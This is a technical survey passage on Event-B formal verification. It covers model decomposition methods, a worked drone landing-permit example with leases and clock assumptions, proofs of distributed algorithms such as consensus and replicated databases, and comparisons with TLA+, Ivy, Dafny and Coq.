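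Felix Schaber of Hitachi Rail proposes a different criterion in the *Proceedings of the 12th Rodin User and Developer Workshop, 2025*. In promise-driven modelling, the engineer first models the behavior that is least likely to change, because a change to an early machine can affect every machine that refines it. Schaber applied this to a moving-block system, which tells trains how far and how fast they may go (their movement authority) without dividing the track into fixed sections. An external system proposes a movement authority, and the moving-block system sends it to the train only if it grants it. A safety analysis first divided the system into controllers and identified the constraints on each. A log of promises then linked the expected behavior to the Event-B model, and railway experts with no experience of formal methods could discuss animations of the model.

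Modelling revealed open points and possible gaps in the design, and Schaber's team discharged the proof obligations. But the abstract doesn't compare the method with another way of ordering the steps, so it is unclear how much rework the method saved. Under this criterion, an early step in the drones' refinement chain would introduce the rule that a drone lands only with a permit. The operators could easily change how many permits a drone may hold and how often it may return them, so these details belong near the end.

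## Splitting a global model into components

M1 describes the controller, the radio and all the drones in one machine, although no real component has access to all five of its variables. To build the system, the engineer has to divide M1 into parts that match separate pieces of hardware or software.

The requirement that no pad holds two drones concerns the whole fleet, so it could not be stated in a model of a single drone. Butler therefore first proves such properties with simple global variables, then distributes the system. He treats a distributed system as a concurrent one whose components share only message buffers, such as `sent` and `back` in M1.

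Hoang, Iliasov and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey on Event-B Decomposition*, recommend four stages: state the global properties in an abstract machine, refine it until its structure fits the planned split, split it, and develop the parts separately. M0 belongs to the first stage and M1 to the second. Silva, Pascal and colleagues, in *Decomposition Tool for Event-B*, warn that parts split off too early may be too abstract to refine without knowing more about the others, while a late split brings little benefit. Splitting M0 would be too early, because its only variable is `on`, which leaves nothing to give the controller. Waiting until the model included message formats and battery levels would be too late, because most of the proofs would already have involved every variable in the system.

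### One landing, three events

Between M0 and M1, a single landing became three events: `grant`, `receive` and `land`. Butler calls this atomicity decomposition and draws it as a tree:

```
M0                   land(d,p)
            ┌────────────┼───────────┐
            ┆            ┆           ┃
M1     grant(d,p)  receive(d,p)  land(d,p)
```

The events in the lower row happen from left to right. A solid line means that the lower event refines the upper one, and a dashed line means that it refines `skip`. Butler also uses an oval marked "par" for a subtree that runs in many copies at once, here one for each drone-pad pair. The copies can interleave, so d2 may land first even if the controller grants d1 a permit first. Taking off has its own tree, with a solid line to `take_off` and a dashed line to `collect`.

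An engineer can turn a tree into a machine by giving each event a control variable that holds the set of copies for which the event has happened. The guard of `receive(d,p)` then requires `d ↦ p` to be in the set for `grant` but not yet in the set for `receive`. Salehi Fathabadi (2012) gives formal rules for this translation, and a Rodin plug-in that applies them, in *An approach to atomicity decomposition in the Event-B formal method*.

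The tree specifies only the order of events within each copy. If M1 had no other guards, the controller could grant p1 to both d1 and d2, and both could land there. The GRD obligation for `land` would fail. The variable `free` prevents this, but it does not follow from the tree, so the engineer has to think of it. Butler's file-writing example also needs variables that his tree doesn't supply, including a buffer for the new contents.

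### Splitting M1 by shared events

In Butler's method, each variable goes to exactly one part. An event that uses variables from several parts becomes a shared event, and each part receives the guards and actions that involve its own variables. The parts carry out a shared event together in one step, and only when all their guards for that event hold.

For M1, the Controller gets `free`, the Network gets `sent` and `back`, and Drones gets `held` and `on`. In the table, guards come before the arrow and actions after it.

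| Event | Controller | Network | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grant` | p ∈ free → free := free ∖ {p} | → sent := sent ∪ {d ↦ p} | – |
| `receive` | – | d ↦ p ∈ sent → sent := sent ∖ {d ↦ p} | → held := held ∪ {d ↦ p} |
| `land` | – | – | d ∉ dom(on), d ↦ p ∈ held → on := on ∪ {d ↦ p} |
| `take_off` | – | → back := back ∪ {p} | d ↦ p ∈ on → on := on ∖ {d ↦ p}, held := held ∖ {d ↦ p} |
| `collect` | → free := free ∪ {p} | p ∈ back → back := back ∖ {p} | – |

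Each guard and action mentions the variables of only one part, so M1 can be split without further changes. Where a part has no guard, it needs one that gives the parameters a type, such as `p ∈ PAD`. The shared parameters act as messages. In `grant`, the Controller limits `p` to free pads, and the Network accepts whatever pad the Controller supplies. The Controller and Drones share no events, so all communication between them passes through the Network and can take time.

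Some machines are harder to separate. Suppose the controller also announced the number of free pads by setting a Network variable with `note := card(free)`. This action uses variables from both the Controller and the Network. The solution is to add a parameter `n`, with the guard `n = card(free)` in the Controller and the action `note := n` in the Network. Butler uses the same technique to send the size of a file.

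**Independent refinement.** After the split, different people can refine the three parts without consulting each other. Silva and Butler, in *Shared Event Composition/Decomposition in Event-B*, prove that the refined parts, put back together, refine the original machine. Suppose the gluing invariants for two parts are J₁ and J₂. The gluing invariant for the whole is `J₁ ∧ J₂`. For each shared event, the engineer would have to show that both abstract parts can take a matching step:

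`∃v₁′,v₂′ · (S₁(v₁′) ∧ S₂(v₂′))`

Here S₁ and S₂ state what a matching step means for each part. Since the parts have no variables in common, this is equivalent to

`(∃v₁′ · S₁(v₁′)) ∧ (∃v₂′ · S₂(v₂′))`

and the refinement proof for each part has already established its half. The parts must still agree on the names and parameter values of shared events. If the Network replaced the pair `d ↦ p` with an encoded message, the parts at the other end would need a matching change.

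Butler's notes cover only safety, and refining components independently can make the system get stuck. Suppose permits are on their way to d1 and d2. One engineer refines Network so that d1's permit must arrive first, and another refines Drones so that d2's must. Each refinement is correct, but together they prevent `receive` from happening.

In Rodin's decomposition plug-in, the engineer names the parts and allocates every variable to a part, and the plug-in then generates the new machines. If a guard or action mixes variables from different parts, the plug-in rejects it as too complex to decompose, and the engineer has to add a parameter. The Event-B wiki's *Decomposition Plug-in User Guide* warns that running the split again overwrites the generated machines without confirmation, so engineers should make their changes in refinements of those machines.

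M1's variant still limits how many new events can happen in a row in the whole system, but the parts do not inherit it. Any new events engineers add to the parts need their own variants.

### The invariant that no part can prove

On its own, the Drones machine allows this run:

`receive(d1, p1)`, `receive(d2, p1)`, `land(d1, p1)`, `land(d2, p1)`

In Drones, `receive` accepts any drone and any pad, so two drones can hold the permit for the same pad and both end up on it. The invariant `oneHeld`, which says that only one drone holds the permit for a pad, is therefore unprovable there. The proof in M1 used the guard `d ↦ p ∈ sent`, which is now in the Network, and the invariant `parts`, which keeps each pad in exactly one place. `parts` mentions variables from all three components, so it can't be an invariant of any one of them.

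The proof about the whole system still holds because the split only distributes M1's guards and actions among the three parts. When the parts run together, their shared events are exactly M1's events, and the run above is impossible because the Network never has a second permit for p1 to deliver. As in any refinement, M1's invariants carry over to the refined parts, taken together. The Drones machine allows more than the drones will ever do as part of the system, which matters only when an engineer wants to prove something about Drones alone.

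Silva and Butler's main example loses a security property in the same way. Their file system has an invariant that the clearance level of each file's owner is higher than the file's classification. The split puts the set of files in one part and the clearance levels, owners and classifications in the other, so neither part keeps the invariant.

The plug-in leaves out any invariant that spans several parts, such as `parts`. It adds a typing theorem where one is needed, so the Controller would specify only that `free` is a set of pads. The sources disagree about invariants on a single part's variables, such as `oneHeld`. Silva and colleagues write that a shared-event split keeps only typing invariants, but Silva (2012), in *Supporting Development of Event-B Models*, writes that the tool adds single-part invariants automatically. It is therefore worth checking whether the generated machine contains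 `oneHeld`. If it does, the invariant's proof obligation for `receive` is false in Drones, with the counterexample `held = {d1 ↦ p1}`, `d = d2` and `p = p1`, and an engineer who did not know about the split might waste hours trying to prove it.

**Strengthening the guard.** Before splitting M1, the engineer can add a guard to `receive`:

grd2: `p ∉ ran(held)`

In M1, this guard is redundant because it follows from `d ↦ p ∈ sent` and `parts`. But it mentions only `held`, so it goes to Drones, where it makes `oneHeld` provable in Drones alone. Since every parked drone holds the permit for its pad, it is also provable there that no pad holds two drones. The Network has the same problem with `oneSent`, and the guard `p ∉ ran(sent)` in `grant` solves it.

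These guards do not restore `parts`. The Controller, taken alone, can still put a pad on its free list while a drone is standing on it, because only the Network's half of `collect` checks that the permit has come back. A real drone also cannot evaluate the new guard in `receive`, because the guard depends on the permits of the whole fleet. The GRD obligation requires any later refinement of Drones to keep the guard or imply it. The guard is useful for proving properties of the fleet, but it makes it harder to model individual drones.

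An engineer can also start with separate machines and combine them, which Silva and Butler call composition. A composed machine lists its parts, the events they share and a composition invariant, which can include variables from every part. If the parts satisfy their own invariants, the engineer only has to prove that the events preserve the composition invariant. For the drones, this invariant would consist of `parts`, `oneSent` and `oneHeld`. These proofs would repeat work already done for M1, so composition makes more sense when the parts exist before the global model. In 2012, Silva's composition tool could not generate these proof obligations directly, so users had to expand the composed machine into an ordinary one.

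### Splitting by shared variables

Abrial and Stefan Hallerstede proposed dividing the events and letting the parts share variables. If the engineer gives `grant` and `collect` to the Controller and the other three events to Drones, then `free` is private to the Controller, and `held` and `on` are private to Drones. Both parts use `sent` and `back`, so each gets a copy, and there is no separate Network.

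Each part also needs to know how the other one may change the shared variables. The plug-in therefore adds external events, which imitate the other part's events. To build one, it turns the other part's private variables into parameters and keeps only the actions on shared variables. Drones receives this version of `grant`:

```
grant  (external)
  any d, p, free where
    free ⊆ PAD
    d ∈ DRONE
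    p ∈ free
  then  sent := sent ∪ {d ↦ p}  end
```

Drones also has an external version of `collect`, and the Controller has external versions of `receive` and `take_off`. `land` changes no shared variable, so it has no external version.

The parts can be refined independently as long as nobody changes the shared variables or the external events. Rodin enforces this by reporting an error if a shared variable disappears or an external event gains a guard. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the shared variables must be concrete before the split. For the drones, the engineer must therefore settle the format of the radio messages first, whereas a shared-event split would let the engineer choose it later, when refining the Network.

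An invariant goes to a part only if the part has all the variables it mentions, so `parts` is lost here too. The Event-B wiki's *Event Model Decomposition* suggests a way to keep some of the information. Before the split, the engineer adds a theorem in which the missing variables are replaced by "there exists":

`∃f · partition(PAD, f, ran(sent), ran(held), back)`

This theorem is easy to prove in M1, with `free` as the example. It goes in Drones, which has the other three variables. It implies that no permit on its way to a drone is for a pad whose permit another drone holds, and from this the engineer can prove in Drones that `receive` preserves `oneHeld`. But the engineer cannot prove in Drones alone that the theorem stays true, because the parameter `free` in the external `grant` could include a pad whose permit is already held. Under the plug-in's specification, the parts should not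 have to repeat proofs already done for the whole machine, so the engineer has to rely on M1 to know that the theorem stays true.

The same idea is useless for the shared-event split. Drones has neither `sent` nor `back` there, so the theorem would have to be that some values of `f`, `sent` and `back` complete the partition. That is true whatever `held` contains, since `f` can be all the remaining pads and the other two sets can be empty.

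### Modules with interfaces

Space Systems Finland used Event-B to model part of the on-board software for BepiColombo, a European mission to Mercury. The company found the specification hard to understand and its parts hard to reuse. Iliasov, Troubitsyna and colleagues responded by adding modules to Event-B in *Supporting Reuse in Event B Development*. A module has an interface, which lists the variables other machines can see and the operations they can call. Each operation has a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the module guarantees.

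The controller's list of free pads could be a module with this interface:

| Operation | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `take` | free ≠ ∅ | result ∈ free ∧ free′ = free ∖ {result} |
| `put_back(p)` | p ∉ free | free′ = free ∪ {p} |

The event `grant` would then call `take` and send a permit for the pad it returned. The engineer has to prove two things about each call:

- the caller's guards and the module's invariant imply the precondition;
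- the postcondition and the module's invariant imply whatever the caller needs.

The proof that `grant` preserves `parts` requires the pad returned by `take` to have been free, so it would fail if the postcondition of `take` guaranteed only some pad in PAD. Hoang and colleagues recommend starting with weak postconditions and using the unproved obligations to decide how to strengthen them, so that the interface exposes as little of the module as possible. Unlike in the other two methods, the calling machine can still include `parts`, because `free` is visible in the interface.

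One team can refine the module while another refines the caller. The module's events must fulfil the postconditions and be able to run whenever a call is allowed. The caller must keep its calls but may refine their parameters. A separate Rodin plug-in supports modules.

Iliasov and colleagues define a call as three events, which pass the parameters, run the operation and use the result. The caller's other events have to wait until the third has happened. This suits a list inside the controller but not the radio link, since the drones have to keep flying while a message is on its way.

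### Choosing a method

Hoang and colleagues applied all three methods to one system, in which a user's database and a server's must match whenever no update is in progress. They proved this property before splitting the model when they used shared events or shared variables, but at the end when they used modules. They needed several attempts to find the right interfaces for the modules. Because the modules were loosely connected, it was easier to change or add one without affecting the proofs of the others.

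| | Shared events | Shared variables | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer allocates | variables | events | operations |
| Parts interact through | joint events and parameters | common variables | calls |
| Fixed after the split | names and parameter values of joint events | shared variables and external events | calls and the interface |
| Best suited to | components that exchange messages | parallel programs that use the same data | reusable or separately supplied components |

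The drones and the controller exchange messages, so shared events fit best. An engineer could also combine the methods, for example by splitting off the controller and then using a module for the free list.

All three methods add to the code that has to be trusted. A mistake in the decomposition plug-in could produce parts that together do not match the original machine. Bodeveix, Filali and colleagues (2017), in *An Event-B framework for the validation of Event-B refinement plugins*, aimed to address this by modelling Event-B projects in Event-B itself. In their model, new machines may replace old ones only if the combined state stays the same. The paper describes work still in progress.

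### One model per drone

The Drones machine describes the whole fleet, because `held` and `on` contain the permits and positions of every drone. A programmer writing the software for one drone needs a model of that drone alone. The plug-in allocates whole variables to components, so the engineer first has to give each drone its own variables.

With two drones, a context would add the axiom `partition(DRONE, {d1}, {d2})`. A refinement would replace `held` with two sets of pads, linked to it by the gluing invariant

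`held = ({d1} × held1) ∪ ({d2} × held2)`

and do the same for `on`. It would also split `receive`, `land` and `take_off` into one version for each drone. For example, `land1` needs only `on1 = ∅` and `p ∈ held1`. The engineer should do this before the first split, because the Network shares `receive` and `take_off` and needs matching versions. The guard `p ∉ ran(held)` would have to go, because it would become `p ∉ held1 ∪ held2` and tie the drones together again. The requirement itself, now `on1 ∩ on2 = ∅`, would span two parts and hold only because of the proof about M1.

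This approach fixes the number of drones, and a fleet of 20 would need 60 events for the drones alone. Silva proposes generic instantiation to avoid repeating the work. The engineer develops one generic model, refines it as far as necessary, and then creates copies by replacing its sets and constants and renaming its variables and events. The proofs carry over to each copy if the generic model's axioms, rewritten with that copy's sets and constants, can be proved as theorems. In Silva's metro system, which is split in several rounds into trains, carriages and finally doors, one generic door model is used for both emergency and service doors. For the drones, the generic model would contain a constant `me`, which would be d1 in one copy and d2 in the next. Silva designed this technique but had built only the renaming tool for it by 2012.

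For a fleet of unspecified size, the engineer can keep Drones as one machine and check that each event uses only the data of `d`, the drone that carries it out. All three events pass this check if `receive` does not have the extra guard. `receive` adds a permit to `d`, `land` reads the position and permits of `d`, and `take_off` changes only these. A program for one drone can then follow the events with `d` fixed to that drone. The plug-in does not prove that any number of such programs together behave like Drones, because the engineer has to name each part in advance, so this needs a separate argument outside the tool.

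## Proving distributed algorithms, with messages and failures

M1 is correct only if the radio eventually delivers every message, and it has no event for a drone that breaks down. To drop these assumptions, the engineer adds message loss and crashes to the model as events. Like a landing, each can happen whenever its guard is true, and the proofs cover every moment at which it might.

### The network as a set

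In M1, `sent` is a set, and sets have no order. The event `receive` can deliver any permit in it, so the proofs about M1 already cover messages that overtake each other. Other faults require changes to the machine:

| Fault | Change to M1 | Effect on the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | none | none |
| Loss | a new event removes a permit from `sent` | `parts` fails, because the pad is then in none of the four places |
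| Duplication | `receive` leaves the permit in `sent` | `parts` fails, because the pad is in `sent` and `held` at once |
| Crash | a drone in a new set `failed` can no longer act | the safety proofs still work, but the drone's pad stays out of use |
| Forgery | a new event adds any permit to `sent` | `parts` fails, and two drones can get permits for one pad |

A duplicated message can cause a collision. Suppose d1 lands on p1, leaves and returns the permit, and the controller gives p1 to d2. If a second copy of d1's old permit now arrives, both drones may land on p1.

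Loss is easier to handle. In *Integrating Proved State-Based Models for Constructing Correct Distributed Algorithms*, Andriamiarina, Méry and Singh model a protocol that routes one message to many destinations. They use three sets, `sent`, `got` and `lost`, and prove that no message is in both `got` and `lost`. One event loses a message and another resends it. In M1, adding a set of lost permits as a fifth part of the partition would make `parts` provable, and the pad would stay out of use until the controller resent the permit.

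Proving that a message eventually arrives requires further assumptions. Andriamiarina and colleagues write P ⇝ Q ("P leads to Q") to mean that whenever P holds, Q eventually holds. Their fairness condition guarantees only that if some event stays possible, some event eventually happens. The network could still lose every copy of a message, so they also assume that no message stays lost forever. Because the leads-to relation is transitive, they can divide the protocol into three phases, develop each separately and join them by proving that each phase ends in a state where the next can begin.

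In *Rigorous Design of Distributed Transactions* (Yadav, 2008), messages never disappear. One variable records who sent each message, and another records which sites have received it. A site can receive any message it has not already received. This model suits broadcasts, where many sites receive the same message.

### Taking back a silent drone's permit

Suppose d1 receives a permit for p1 and then stops answering. It may have crashed, or its radio may have failed while it is on its way to the pad. The controller cannot tell which, and without a way to take the permit back it loses the pad for good. The engineer adds an event to M1:

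```
reclaim
  any p where
    grd1:  p ∈ PAD ∖ free
  then  free := free ∪ {p}  end
```

Rodin generates the obligation `reclaim/parts/INV`, whose goal is

`partition(PAD, free ∪ {p}, ran(sent), ran(held), back)`

By hypothesis, a pad that is not in `free` is in one of the other three sets, so after the event it is in two. The goal is false in every state where `reclaim` can happen. No additional invariant can help, and the only guards that would make the obligation provable would stop the event from ever happening. The fault is real, as this run shows:

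`grant(d1, p1)`, `receive(d1, p1)`, `reclaim(p1)`, `grant(d2, p1)`, `receive(d2, p1)`, `land(d1, p1)`, `land(d2, p1)`

`reclaim` should not also delete the permit from `sent`, `held` and `back`, because the controller would then be changing the memory of a drone that it can't reach. All the proofs succeed with this deletion and a guard that the pad is empty. Splitting the machine by shared events makes the problem visible, because Drones would have to take part in `reclaim`.

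The permit has to run out by itself. Engineers call such a permit a lease. In a new machine, M2, a permit is a triple `d ↦ p ↦ t`, where `t` is the time at which it ends. The controller keeps the current leases in a variable `lease`, a partial function from pads to pairs of a drone and a time, and a pad without a lease is free. The variable `now` is the controller's clock and `clock(d)` is the clock of drone `d`. A sensor on each pad tells the controller whether the pad is empty. To keep the example short, drones in M2 never return permits, so `back` and `collect` disappear. M2 refines M0 directly, and these are its two most important events:

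```
land  refines land
  any d, p, t where
    grd1:  d ∉ dom(on)
    grd2:  d ↦ p ↦ t ∈ held
    grd3:  clock(d) < t
  then  on := on ∪ {d ↦ p}  end

reclaim  (new)
  any d, p, t where
    grd1:  p ↦ (d ↦ t) ∈ lease
    grd2:  t + lag ≤ now
    grd3:  p ∉ ran(on)
  then  lease := lease ∖ {p ↦ (d ↦ t)}  end
```

Three invariants replace `parts`:

- `live`: `∀d,p,t · d ↦ p ↦ t ∈ sent ∪ held ∧ clock(d) < t ⇒ p ↦ (d ↦ t) ∈ lease`. The controller has a record of every permit that has not run out.
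- `parked`: `∀d,p · d ↦ p ∈ on ⇒ (∃t · p ↦ (d ↦ t) ∈ lease)`. Every parked drone has the lease on its pad.
- `sync`: `∀d · now ≤ clock(d) + lag`. No drone's clock is more than `lag` behind the controller's.

Proving that `land` refines M0's version requires showing that the pad is empty. By `live`, the lease on `p` belongs to `d`. If some drone `e` were on `p`, then by `parked` the lease would belong to `e`. A pad has only one lease, so `e` would be `d`, but `d` is not parked.

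The proof that `reclaim` preserves `live` needs the assumption about clocks. Suppose a permit for `p` had not run out. Then `live` implies that it is the permit in the controller's record, so `clock(d) < t`. But `sync` and grd2 imply `clock(d) ≥ now − lag ≥ t`, a contradiction.

For example, suppose d1's lease ends at 100 seconds and `lag` is 2. Drone d1 stops trying to land when its own clock reads 100, and the controller waits until its clock reads 102 before giving the pad to d2. If d1's clock were 5 seconds behind the controller's, it would read 97 at that moment, and d1 could still land during the next three seconds. A fast clock would only make d1 stop trying early.

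M2 maintains `sync` with a guard that stops the controller's clock from advancing when a drone's clock is too far behind. Real clocks advance independently, so the hardware has to ensure that the guard holds. A drone that can still land after its clock has stopped would violate it. Landing is also still a single step in M2, so a real drone has to touch down, not just begin its descent, before the lease ends.

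In return, M2 tolerates a much worse network than M1. Its `receive` event can leave the permit in `sent`, which models duplication, and another event can delete permits at any time, which models loss. A second copy of a permit does no harm, since the pad is reserved for the same drone until the lease ends. Forged permits would still break the proof. However, a pad stays reserved after its drone has left, and a drone that breaks down on a pad blocks it until someone removes it. M2 also loses M1's guarantee of progress, because the clocks can tick forever while nothing else happens.

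Some timeouts can be modelled without a clock. In Yadav's model of a replicated database, one event represents the coordinator aborting a transaction because a site is silent. The event's guards check neither time nor silence, so it can happen at any moment before the coordinator has decided. The proofs still succeed because aborting an undecided transaction never makes the copies of the database inconsistent. The controller has no such harmless option, because giving the pad to another drone too early can cause a collision.

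Event-B has no built-in notion of time, so engineers build clocks from ordinary variables and events, as in M2. *Time constraint patterns for event B development* (Cansell, Méry and Rehm, 2007) describes a reusable pattern for adding time constraints in a refinement step. They started from a model of a leader election protocol.

### Leader election and reference counting

That protocol belongs to IEEE 1394, a standard for connecting devices by cable. The devices form a network without loops and must choose one as leader. In the most abstract model, a single event picks the leader and arranges the others in a tree below it. Refinement then replaces this event with messages between neighbors.

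Two neighbors can each ask the other to be the leader. They can't break the tie by comparing identifiers because, according to a page from the University of Stirling, the nodes have none during this phase. Each waits for a random time and tries again. The ties could in principle continue forever, though the probability of this is zero. Event-B's standard proof obligations don't account for probability, so *Designing old and new distributed algorithms by replaying an incremental proof-based development* gives no proof of termination, and its model resolves a tie in an abstract event that has access to the global state. *Proved Development of the Real-Time Properties* models the tie-breaking protocol separately, adds time constraints step by step, and includes a safety proof.

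The developers later went back to the IEEE 1394 development and made different choices at some steps, which produced two new election algorithms. Both need fewer messages because they don't use acknowledgements or confirmations. One prevents ties by giving the nodes priorities, so it needs a network in which the nodes can be ranked.

For another leader election protocol, developers modelled the application together with the middleware that carries its messages, then decomposed the model to obtain the program for the network. The model therefore included the assumptions about the middleware from the start.

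Distributed reference counting determines when computers can delete a shared resource. A counter tracks references to the resource, but messages in transit can make the counter out of date. *Formal and Incremental Construction of Distributed Algorithms* develops such an algorithm by refinement. Bryans points out in *Developing a Consensus Algorithm using Stepwise Refinement* that this development leaves out faults. In *A construction of distributed reference counting*, Moreau and Duprat (2001) had already verified an algorithm for the same problem using the proof assistant Coq. They proved safety (while a reference exists, the counter is positive) and liveness (once all references are gone, the counter eventually reaches zero).

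### Replicated databases

Yadav's thesis is the largest of these developments. The abstract model has one database, and each transaction updates it in a single step. The first refinement gives every site its own copy. A coordinating site checks whether the others can carry out the update, and then either every site commits it or every site aborts it. Later refinements add messages and crashes.

The step from one database to many copies was the hardest. It produced 189 of the 307 proof obligations for transactions, and Yadav had to prove 86 of them interactively. Yadav added invariants in five rounds, using the obligations that the prover had left open to find them, before all the proofs succeeded. One open obligation was often not enough to find the right invariant, and Yadav found that looking at several together worked better.

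Transactions can block each other if different sites receive them in different orders, so Yadav also developed three kinds of ordered broadcast. Causal order means that if a site sends a message after receiving another, every site receives the earlier one first. Total order means that all sites receive all messages in the same sequence. The third kind guarantees both. Each abstract model contains the order as a relation between messages, and refinement replaces this relation with something that sites can compute, such as sequence numbers from one designated site.

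The sites use vector clocks for causal order. A vector clock is a list of counters with one entry per site. The published protocol updates the receiver's whole list after each message. Yadav's proofs showed that updating only the sender's entry in that list is enough.

The model allows only mild failures. A crashed site never recovers, the coordinator does not crash during a transaction, and every message eventually arrives. Adding the timeout was also awkward, because Yadav had to insert its event at every level of the refinement chain.

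### Consensus

In a consensus problem, processes that start with different values have to agree on one. Bryans develops Floodset, an algorithm that tolerates up to `t` crashes. It runs for `t + 1` rounds, and in each round every process sends all the values it knows to all the others. Since at most `t` processes crash, at least one round has no crashes. After that round, all the working processes know the same values, and later rounds don't change this. At the end, they all apply the same rule to choose one.

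Suppose there are three processes and `t = 1`. In the first round p2 sends its value to p3 and crashes before sending it to p1. In the second round p3 passes the value on, so p1 and p3 end with the same three values.

Bryans turns this argument into five refinements. The first introduces separate events for the first crash-free round, `j`, and for the rounds before and after it. No process could run this version, because it would have to know `j` in advance. But the three events make the key invariant provable, since each has guards that fit its phase. Bryans then rewrites the events until they differ only in the conditions `r < j`, `r = j` and `r > j` on the current round `r`, and merges them into one. The merger requires a trivial proof that one of these conditions always holds. The last refinement adds individual messages and a network.

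The final model still uses some global knowledge, because the event that ends a round checks whether all working processes have received their messages. Bryans suggests that a real system would use timers for this. The proofs cover agreement and the requirement that the chosen value was some process's initial value. For termination, Bryans relied on a ProB check with three processes.

A Byzantine component may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different values to different receivers. *Deductive Verification of a Byzantine Agreement Protocol* (Krenický and Ulbrich, 2010) models a protocol in which one module, the transmitter, sends a value and the others pass it on with their signatures. In each round, the new messages are an arbitrary subset of those that modules could produce by relaying what they received. Refinements then require the correct modules to relay everything, while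 faulty ones may still drop messages.

A faulty transmitter can send different values to different modules, but no module can forge a message. Every message carries the set of modules it has passed through. After enough rounds, this set is larger than the number of arbitrarily faulty modules, so it contains a module that relayed the message to everyone. The proofs work for any number of modules, even infinitely many, as long as only finitely many are faulty.

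| Development | Proof obligations | Proved automatically | Faults in the model | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav, transactions | 307 | 62% | crashes of participating sites | crash of the coordinator, recovery, loss |
| Yadav, three ordered broadcasts | 384 | 66% | none | crashes, loss |
| Bryans, Floodset | – | over 75% | crashes | loss, proof of termination |
| Krenický and Ulbrich | 322 | 23% | dropped messages, a two-faced transmitter | forged messages |

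These percentages come from tools of different ages, so they are a poor guide to what Rodin can do today. Yadav used Click'n'Prove, a predecessor of Rodin, and Krenický and Ulbrich used Rodin 1.0 and 1.1. The models also account for some of the difference. Krenický and Ulbrich's messages have four or more components, whereas Event-B's operators work best on pairs. Their 106 invariants also include many "for all" statements that the provers of the time rarely instantiated automatically. The whole development took them about three person-months.

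### The same problems in other tools

Event-B is one of several ways to verify such algorithms, and the alternatives differ mainly in what they prove and how much of the work a person does.

TLA+ is a specification language based on set theory and temporal logic, and its proof system, TLAPS, checks proofs that a person writes as a hierarchy of small steps. Chand, Liu and Stoller (2016), in *Formal Verification of Multi-Paxos for Distributed Consensus*, used it to prove the safety of Multi-Paxos, the version of Paxos that agrees on a series of values. A later proof cut the length from about 1,000 lines to about 500 by recording all past messages and deriving other facts from that record. It also needed 54% fewer handwritten invariants. By then the older proofs no longer passed in the current version of TLAPS. TLA+ proofs can also use refinement, as Event-B does. Lamport, in *Mechanically Checked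 Safety Proof of a Byzantine Paxos Algorithm*, derived a Byzantine protocol by refining a version of Paxos and published the TLA+ proofs.

The tool Ivy makes the solver more predictable by limiting what the user can write. *Paxos Made EPR (2017)* describes how to express Paxos in a decidable logic, where a solver can in principle always settle whether a formula is valid. The logic restricts how "for all" and "there exists" may alternate. For the drones, the user could state that every pad has some drone, but not also that every drone has some pad, because the two statements form a cycle. The method produced safety proofs for Paxos and five variants, and for three of the variants these were the first machine-checked proofs. The user still has to find the invariants, which turned out much like those in proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

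Other projects verify executable programs. IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project from 2015, used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove safety and liveness for two working distributed systems. A team using Coq verified an implementation of the consensus protocol Raft with about 50,000 lines of proof.

| Approach | Subject of the proof | Automatic part | Source of the invariants |
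|---|---|---|---|
| Event-B | a design | 23% to over 75% of obligations in the examples above | the engineer, guided by failed proofs |
| TLA+ with TLAPS | a design | checking each written step | the proof's author |
| Ivy | mainly a design | each obligation, given the invariants | the user, guided by counterexamples |
| Dafny or Coq | running code | much in Dafny, little in Coq | the programmers |
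| Specialised model checking | a design | everything | none needed |

The last row refers to model checkers for algorithms whose steps depend on counting messages. Researchers have used one to check a blockchain's consensus algorithm for any number of processes, provided that fewer than a third are Byzantine. These checkers avoid the search for invariants, but only for algorithms of that form. For other algorithms, people still do most of the searching, though some now use language models for it.

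Recent work mostly concerns proving stronger properties and combining verified code with ordinary code. *AdoB* (Honoré, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses refinement in a proof assistant to treat crash and Byzantine faults together, and it also covers liveness. Rhee, Yi and colleagues (2026) propose verifying only the consensus service and leaving the surrounding application as ordinary code that developers can test. Their method has to handle resources shared by the verified and unverified parts, which traditional refinement between components cannot express.

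Event-B is less prominent in this recent work. *ABZ 2026, Program (2026)*, the program of a conference on state-based methods including B, lists an invited talk by Dominique Méry on developing distributed algorithms in Event-B. But in the session on concurrent and distributed systems, four of the five talks have Alloy (another modelling language) or TLA+ in their titles, and none has Event-B.

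## Modelling autonomous vehicles, robots and learned controllers

The drones in M1 and M2 follow fixed rules. An autonomous system also pursues goals, works in changing surroundings, relies on imperfect sensors and makes decisions that no engineer wrote down. Event-B has no special notation for these features, so engineers model them with ordinary variables, events, guards and axioms.

| What autonomy adds | Usual form in Event-B | Example for the drones |
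|---|---|---|
| A goal | an event that may reach a set of final states, with a later proof that it does | every parcel is delivered |
| Moving surroundings | events outside the system's control, with guards that limit them | a gust moves a drone at most 1 metre per second |
| Sensing errors | one variable for the true value, one for the measured value and a bound on the difference | the altimeter is accurate to 0.5 metres |
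| Unspecified decisions | an event whose parameters may take any value that the guards allow | which drone gets the next free pad |

The limits in the second and third rows are assumptions about the world, like the assumption in Abrial's bridge model that cars pass only on green. If the limits are too tight, the theorem does not cover some situations that will occur. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, point out that most verification of software agents covers only some of the environments an agent could meet.

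### Robots that share a goal

The cleaning robots of Pereverzeva and colleagues show how a goal becomes part of a model. Their first machine has one variable, `goal`, and one event:

```
Body  (anticipated)
  when  goal ≠ compl
  then  goal :∈ {incompl, compl}  end
```

The event is anticipated because it may leave the goal incomplete any number of times. Six refinements add the detail needed to prove that the cleaning ends:

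| Refinement | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1 | zones: the goal is complete exactly when every zone is clean |
| 2 | sectors: a zone is clean exactly when all its sectors are |
| 3 | robots, base stations, tasks and each station's map |
| 4 | messages about cleaned sectors |
| 5 | robot failures, and robots that move between stations |
| 6 | base station failures |

In the third refinement, `Body` splits into `TaskSuccess` and `TaskFailure`. The variant is the number of dirty sectors plus the number of robots attached to a station. A success lowers the number of dirty sectors and a failure lowers the number of attached robots, so with 12 dirty sectors and five robots, at most 17 tasks can end before the work stops.

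The work could also stop if every robot broke down, but the model excludes this by assumption. The robot failure event has the guard `card(active) > 1`, so the last working robot never fails. The team assumes the same of the last base station.

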